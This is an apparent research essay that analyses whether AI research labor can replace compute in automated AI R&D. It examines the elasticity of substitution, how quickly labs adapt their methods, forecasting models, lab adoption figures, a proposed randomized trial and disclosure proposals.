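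Ord describes this kind of growth as faster than exponential but without a vertical asymptote. He shows that growth can have an asymptote only if the time to complete the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, and adapting methods adds time to that loop. An asymptote would again be possible if the half-life kept shrinking as AI researchers improved, but training runs would also have to keep getting shorter.

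Adaptation speed also matters a lot if labor jumps all at once. The next table applies the same function to a lab that suddenly has 900 times today's labor, with λ = 1, φ = 0 and algorithms that currently improve threefold a year. Labor then grows further as the software improves.

| Half-life of adaptation | Software progress in the first year | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Methods never adapt | 1.7 years' worth | 0.8 times today's |
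| Three years | 2.1 years' worth | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 3.5 years' worth | 2.5 times |
| Two weeks | 5.1 years' worth | 1.8 times |
| Methods adapt instantly | 5.2 years' worth | 1.7 times |

At the end of the year, the labs that adapt fastest are progressing more slowly than the lab with the six-month half-life, but only because they have already found more of the easy improvements. A lab with a two-week half-life does almost as well as one that adapts instantly. A lab with a three-year half-life benefits little from its long-run elasticity in the first year, even though that elasticity is one.

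### Testing compute-saving methods takes compute

Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reconfigure research in days or weeks. That is plausible for inventing methods, writing code and reorganizing work, but it is plausible for the whole redesign only if the necessary checks are short. A lab could also prepare new methods before its labor becomes abundant, though it would gain nothing from them until then.

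Skeptics can point out that a lab has to use compute to find out whether a method saves compute. For example, it can't safely replace large runs with predictions until it has checked those predictions against large runs.

In Jones's model, a lab with 900 times the labor and the same chips needs methods that get 30 times as much out of each chip to make full use of that labor. That is about five doublings. Suppose each doubling takes one new method, and the lab has to test each method before it can develop the next. If every test is a three-month training run, the five tests take 15 months. If each new method also halves the time needed for the next test, they take less than six months. Compute-saving methods therefore speed up further adaptation if they also shorten the tests, but not if every method has to be tested at full scale.

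Failed methods slow the redesign. If each test takes three months and only one method in three passes, the redesign takes nearly four years. More AI researchers don't help much once the chips are fully used, because running three tests at once on the same chips makes each take three times as long. Better judgment about which methods to test would help, but so far AI models are only moderately accurate at predicting which research ideas will work.

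Some ways to check a method require less additional compute. A lab can test a prediction technique on training runs it has already completed, which takes almost no compute but is less informative about unfamiliar designs. It can also try new methods in a large run it had already planned, but this allows only one such test per generation of models and risks the whole run if a method fails.

A lab needs compute to learn how to save compute, so adaptation should take longer than thinking alone would, but this doesn't show that adaptation is impossible or must take years. American businesses took decades to adapt to expensive energy, but much of their adaptation involved replacing equipment, whereas a lab can change most of its methods by changing software. If training runs take three months, a half-life of several months seems more plausible than one of days for methods that need checks at full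 scale. Days or weeks could be realistic for work that small runs can test, such as tuning a familiar architecture.

### How forecasting models treat the elasticity

None of the main forecasting models includes a gradual shift from a low short-run elasticity to a higher long-run one. In their simulations for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden fix the elasticity at one throughout and call this an important assumption. They vary the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labor.

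Their cautious estimate of the initial speed-up has part of the same effect as a low short-run elasticity. Their formula gives a speed-up of 15, but they choose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easy improvements. In a CES function with 900 times the labor and equal weights, ignoring duplicated work, speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32 correspond to σ of 0.5, about 0.8 and just over 1. After the start, however, each further gain in labor has the full effect it would have with σ = 1, as if the lab's methods adapted to it immediately.

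Halving the initial speed-up also doubles the time the whole explosion takes. Davidson and Houlden don't test how their results would change if σ were below one. The calculation above suggests the difference could be large, since a fixed σ of 0.71 gives only a third as much software progress in the first year as a σ of one.

One version of the forecast includes a delay for training new models. In that version, a lab has to use some of its software progress to shorten training runs, because otherwise each new generation of AI would arrive too late for progress to keep accelerating. The headline forecast hardly changes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also treats training time as one of two major obstacles, alongside the fixed number of chips. But training a better AI researcher and redesigning the work it does cause separate delays, and a lab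 could face both.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) holds σ fixed within each simulated future, at a value below one. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87. The CES function includes only coding labor, and research taste enters separately as a multiplier on the lab's rate of experiments. Better taste can therefore keep speeding up progress after extra coding labor has stopped helping. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of simulations.

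The model's developers give a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the normal pace for how fast research could go with unlimited coding labor. In the median simulation with Lifland's settings, AI takes five years to go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. A low ceiling on what coding labor can add is one of several changes that could stretch this to more than six and a half years. The model's forecasts are therefore sensitive to the elasticity, but less than they would be if the CES function also included taste.

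Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts mostly because of how quickly AI has become able to complete longer coding tasks, not because of the elasticity. Their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), is more relevant to adaptation. It added a simulation of the training run that a lab needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. To allow for other sequential steps that the model might be missing, Halstead also gave a 25% probability that the transition from full coding automation to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would take at least six months, even if the model predicted a faster one. This is a rough way to include slow adaptation, but it affects only forecasts of a transition shorter than six months.

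Other models leave the question out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, lets hardware improve along with software, so its results don't show how quickly a lab could adapt to a fixed stock of chips.

Tadepalli's model, in which the fixed elasticity is between research tasks, produces an explosion in 49% of simulations. A different elasticity would probably change this share less than one might expect, because it affects the returns to making AI capable of more tasks, which are 3.45 in the main estimate, but not the returns to making AI more efficient, which are only 1.07. Both have to exceed one for an explosion. Even if the elasticity were zero and the other estimates stayed the same, the returns to capability would be about 1.3, so efficiency would still be the tighter limit.

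At the other extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. Under this assumption, software alone cannot drive an explosion, and slower compute growth also slows the growth of AI's abilities, however quickly labs redesign their research.

Labs may soon have much less time to adapt than most of these models allow for. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and most of their methods give dates between February and December. If training runs still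 take three months, a lab that started redesigning its methods in December 2026 could finish two consecutive full-scale tests by July 2027.

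## How to tell whether labor is replacing compute

If AI systems take over most research within a year or two, we should soon be able to tell from labs' own records whether labor is replacing compute. The table lists what we should expect under each position as AI labor gets cheaper and more abundant.

| Measure | σ is low and fixed | σ rises as methods change | σ falls as substitutes run out |
|---|---|---|---|
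| Share of research compute that runs AI researchers | Falls | Falls, then recovers | Rises, then falls |
| Size of a typical experiment relative to the largest training run | Stays about the same | Keeps shrinking | Shrinks, then stops shrinking |
| Results per unit of experimental compute as a lab adds copies of the same AI | Soon level off | Level off, then rise again | Rise a lot, then level off |
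| What a lab would pay for another chip compared with another researcher | Rises steeply | Rises steeply, then falls back | Rises slowly, then steeply |
| Software progress when compute growth slows | Slows and stays slow | Slows, then partly recovers | Holds up, then slows |

Results per unit of experimental compute can show whether labor is replacing compute only if the AI model stays the same, because better models raise those results at any σ, as they did in TasteVal. Prices are easier to interpret. In the CES formula, ten times as much labor per chip makes a chip 25 times as valuable relative to a researcher if σ is 0.71, but only 6 times as valuable if σ is 1.25.

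Labs don't publish these valuations, though their hiring and chip purchases give some indication. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a database of companies' staff and compute, along with a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a lab stopped hiring researchers and kept buying chips, that would fit a low σ, but it would also fit any σ if AI were replacing the researchers.

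Compute growth may slow without anyone planning it. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs, but Epoch AI thinks this could change significantly within a few years as OpenAI and Anthropic expand. Once a lab has most of the available chips, its compute can't grow much faster than the world's supply, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate grows about 3.3-fold a year. Software progress could then slow because σ is low or because ideas are getting harder to find. Comparing labs whose compute growth slowed at different times would help distinguish these explanations.

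OpenAI went through a small version of this test in August 2026, when it restricted research on Astra, its newest model, for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs and total use fell by about 2%. Researchers found other uses for most of the freed GPUs, but OpenAI doesn't report how much they learned from them. If only near-frontier experiments matter, they should have learned much less.

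### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Under the spending-share rule, σ is above one if an input's share grows as the input gets cheaper.

But the increase is too large for the rule to explain. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. With σ = 2, spending on AI labor relative to experiments rises 100-fold only if AI labor becomes 100 times cheaper relative to experiments. With σ = 1.5, it has to become 10,000 times cheaper. Tadepalli estimates that the inference compute needed for a fixed score falls 3.2-fold a year, which implies a drop of only 1.8-fold in six months. For that drop to produce a 100-fold increase in relative spending, σ would have to be about 9.

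A more likely explanation is that AI labor became good enough to use. The rule assumes that a lab was already choosing the best mix of two inputs that both work. A model that can't complete a task isn't worth running at any price. Once it can, a lab may go from almost no use to heavy use within months, whatever the value of σ.

The AI may also have replaced people rather than experiments. OpenAI's figure is a share of compute, so it leaves out wages. Suppose a lab spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on compute, and inference grows from 0.1% to 10% of the compute. Spending on human and AI labor combined rises from about $30 million to $37 million, and spending on experiments falls from about $70 million to $63 million. The ratio of labor spending to experiment spending grows by only 37%, even though inference's share of compute grows 100-fold. Even that 37% increase might be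 temporary, since a lab won't immediately cut its staff when AI takes over some of their work.

OpenAI's other figures also measure adoption. Internal agentic token use grew about 22-fold in the same six months, and OpenAI reports that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Experiments per experimenter reached a record that month, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI cautions that adoption figures don't measure research progress.

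The spending-share rule should work better once adoption is complete. If labor's share of spending then peaks and falls while AI labor keeps getting cheaper, σ is probably below one.

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes one snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but the spending-share rule requires at least two snapshots and the change in prices between them. Anthropic also reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Google says, in a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, that it uses AI "to different degrees depending on the task" in almost all of its coding, technical design and research ideation. Neither statement gives the amount of compute the AI used.

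Evidence that research has sped up also doesn't show whether labor is replacing compute. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. With equal weights on labor and compute, and experimental compute held fixed, doubling the pace of research takes 5.2 times the labor if σ = 0.71, 4 times if σ = 1 and 3.3 times if σ = 2. Nobody can yet measure the value of an hour of AI work precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

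### Asking managers

A cheap way to learn about σ would be to ask research managers how many researchers their team would need to make the same progress with a quarter of its compute. The answer should be 4 times as many if σ = 1, 29 times as many if σ = 0.71 and 3 times as many if σ = 1.25. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking how much managers would gain from twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, but the answers to that would barely depend on σ. Managers could answer the first question once for next month and once for two years from now, after they have had time to change their methods. The gap between the two answers would show how much they expect adaptation to help. Repeating the survey every year would show whether managers' views were changing, but perhaps not whether σ itself was changing.

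Such surveys also have to define progress carefully. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers how much faster research labor would have to become to double overall AI progress. Anthropic's estimate works out to about 40 times. The paper estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies around 8, and its own guess is around 5. If overall progress means software progress, and labor and compute have equal weights, these answers imply a σ of 0.51, 0.59 and 0.74 respectively. If half of overall progress instead comes from growing hardware, software progress has to triple to double the total. An answer of 40 then implies a σ of 0.67, 8 implies 1.12, and 5 implies that labor can replace compute perfectly.

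Managers might not know the answer even if the question is clear. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Why experiments would help

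Ho and Whitfill argue that theory, conceptual arguments and statistics on messy historical data have already yielded most of what they can, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. Their proposals include giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

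Random assignment matters because labs usually give promising projects more people and chips. If those projects produce more discoveries, the extra resources may be the reason, or the projects may have been better to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing labor as well as compute. They acknowledge that this is expensive and suggest using AI labor in place of people.

Another advantage of AI labor is that a lab can restart the same model on the same problem with a different budget, while a person would remember earlier attempts. But the result depends on what current models can do. If an AI can't think of a better way to organize its work, labor will look like a poorer substitute for compute than it would be with more capable researchers.

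Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything. Few organizations can afford frontier-scale tests, and researchers using a flawed model could still misread good data.

### A trial that could detect a changing elasticity

A trial could avoid much of the difficulty of measuring progress by testing how much labor it takes to get the same result with less compute. Because σ depends on which combinations of labor and compute produce equal results, the trial wouldn't need to establish how a benchmark score translates into progress or how quickly ideas get harder to find.

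Each attempt would use copies of one AI model, working without human help on a task such as making a language model cheaper to train. The baseline budget could be 4,000 GPU-hours for experiments, which cost $10,000 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume, and $10,000 of inference for thinking. Other attempts would get a quarter, a sixteenth or a sixty-fourth of the experimental compute, combined with 1, 4, 16 or 64 times the labor, for a total of 13 combinations including the baseline. The lab would track the two budgets separately and count running a model to test it as an experiment, so that no attempt could spend its labor budget on extra experiments.

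The lab would try every combination on six tasks under two conditions. In one, the AI researchers would start with the lab's ordinary methods. In the other, they would first practice on different tasks with their assigned mix of labor and compute, using four times the budget of a scored attempt, and could keep any tools and procedures they developed. Comparing the two would give a rough measure of how much the long-run elasticity exceeds the short-run one. The lab would run the attempts in random order so that changes to its systems didn't affect some combinations more than others.

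A separate group would then use each attempt's best method to retrain a model in a run of 4,000 GPU-hours. The retraining is necessary because an AI with little compute might find tricks that work only in tiny models. The trial would cost about $43 million, roughly 1% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and development compute in 2025. Most of the money would go to the attempts with 64 times the labor.

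The next table shows how much labor it would take to match the baseline result, assuming labor and compute have equal weights at the baseline. In the last row, σ starts at 1.25 and falls, as in the earlier worked example.

| σ | A quarter of the compute | A sixteenth | A sixty-fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 29 times the labor | impossible | impossible |
| 0.91 | 5 times | 47 times | 1,400 times |
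| 1 | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 3 times | 6 times | 9 times |
| Falling from 1.25 | 3 times | 12 times | impossible |

Detecting a falling σ requires deep cuts in compute. With a sixteenth of the compute, a falling σ looks much like a constant σ of one. Extra labor stops being enough to make up for the lost compute only at a sixty-fourth. Cutting compute also lets researchers study extreme mixes of inputs without a million AI researchers. An attempt with 16 times the labor and a sixty-fourth of the compute has 1,024 times the baseline's labor per unit of compute, a slightly larger change than giving a lab 900 times the labor on the same chips.

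The lab would repeat the trial every six months, with new tasks drawn from the same pool so that models couldn't have learned the answers. Each round would test the original AI model and the newest one, comparing each with its own baseline. The original model would have the lab's current tools and procedures, so if it needed less labor than before to make up for the same cut in compute, the lab's methods would have become more flexible. If only the newest model needed less, the improvement more likely came from smarter AI.

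These results would favor each position:

- **A fixed σ:** One value fits all three cuts in compute, practice makes little difference, and later rounds give the same value. If that value is 0.71, even 64 times the labor can't make up for losing fifteen sixteenths of the compute.
- **A rising σ:** Practice greatly reduces the labor needed, for example from 29 times to 5 times with a quarter of the compute, or the original model needs less labor in each round.
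- **A falling σ:** Labor easily makes up for moderate cuts but not for the deepest one, even after practice, or the original model needs more labor in each round.

A small effect of practice would be ambiguous, since the AI might have needed longer to develop new methods. The lab should also vary the scale of the tasks. In later rounds, half the tasks could use models of the original size, and the other half could use models scaled up in proportion to the largest training run. If labor replaced much less compute in the tasks with larger models, that would support the skeptics who count near-frontier experiments.

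The trial couldn't show what happens in frontier training runs, where 4,000 GPU-hours is a tiny amount. It also assumes that only the ratio of labor to compute matters, not the absolute size of the experiments.

### What labs would have to disclose

Labs could provide a good deal of evidence without running a trial by publishing how much compute their AI researchers use, how large their experiments are, and what they pay researchers as opposed to other staff. They don't regularly do so, and outsiders can fill in only some of the gaps. Epoch AI, for example, couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is also unclear which chips count as a lab's own, because cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the labs may not be able to redirect those chips to research.

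Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research and development spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors in a standard format. Current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to measure. OpenAI also favors requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

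*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours and type of every workload, including research and internal inference, and publish a summary. The logs are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they could also show how a lab divides its chips between AI researchers and experiments, and how large the experiments are. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the logs would be accurate enough to track a large share over several years, but not to detect the early growth of a share that started below 1%, as OpenAI's did.

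Estimating σ from these figures would also require a measure of software progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as data that labs rarely share. Loss falls with more training compute as well as with better algorithms, so outsiders would also need to know the training compute to isolate software progress. Pretraining loss also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

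Companies may resist publishing such details because competitors could use them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. But an auditor with access to the raw data could publish an estimate of σ, its margin of error and how it had changed since the last audit, without revealing any experiments.
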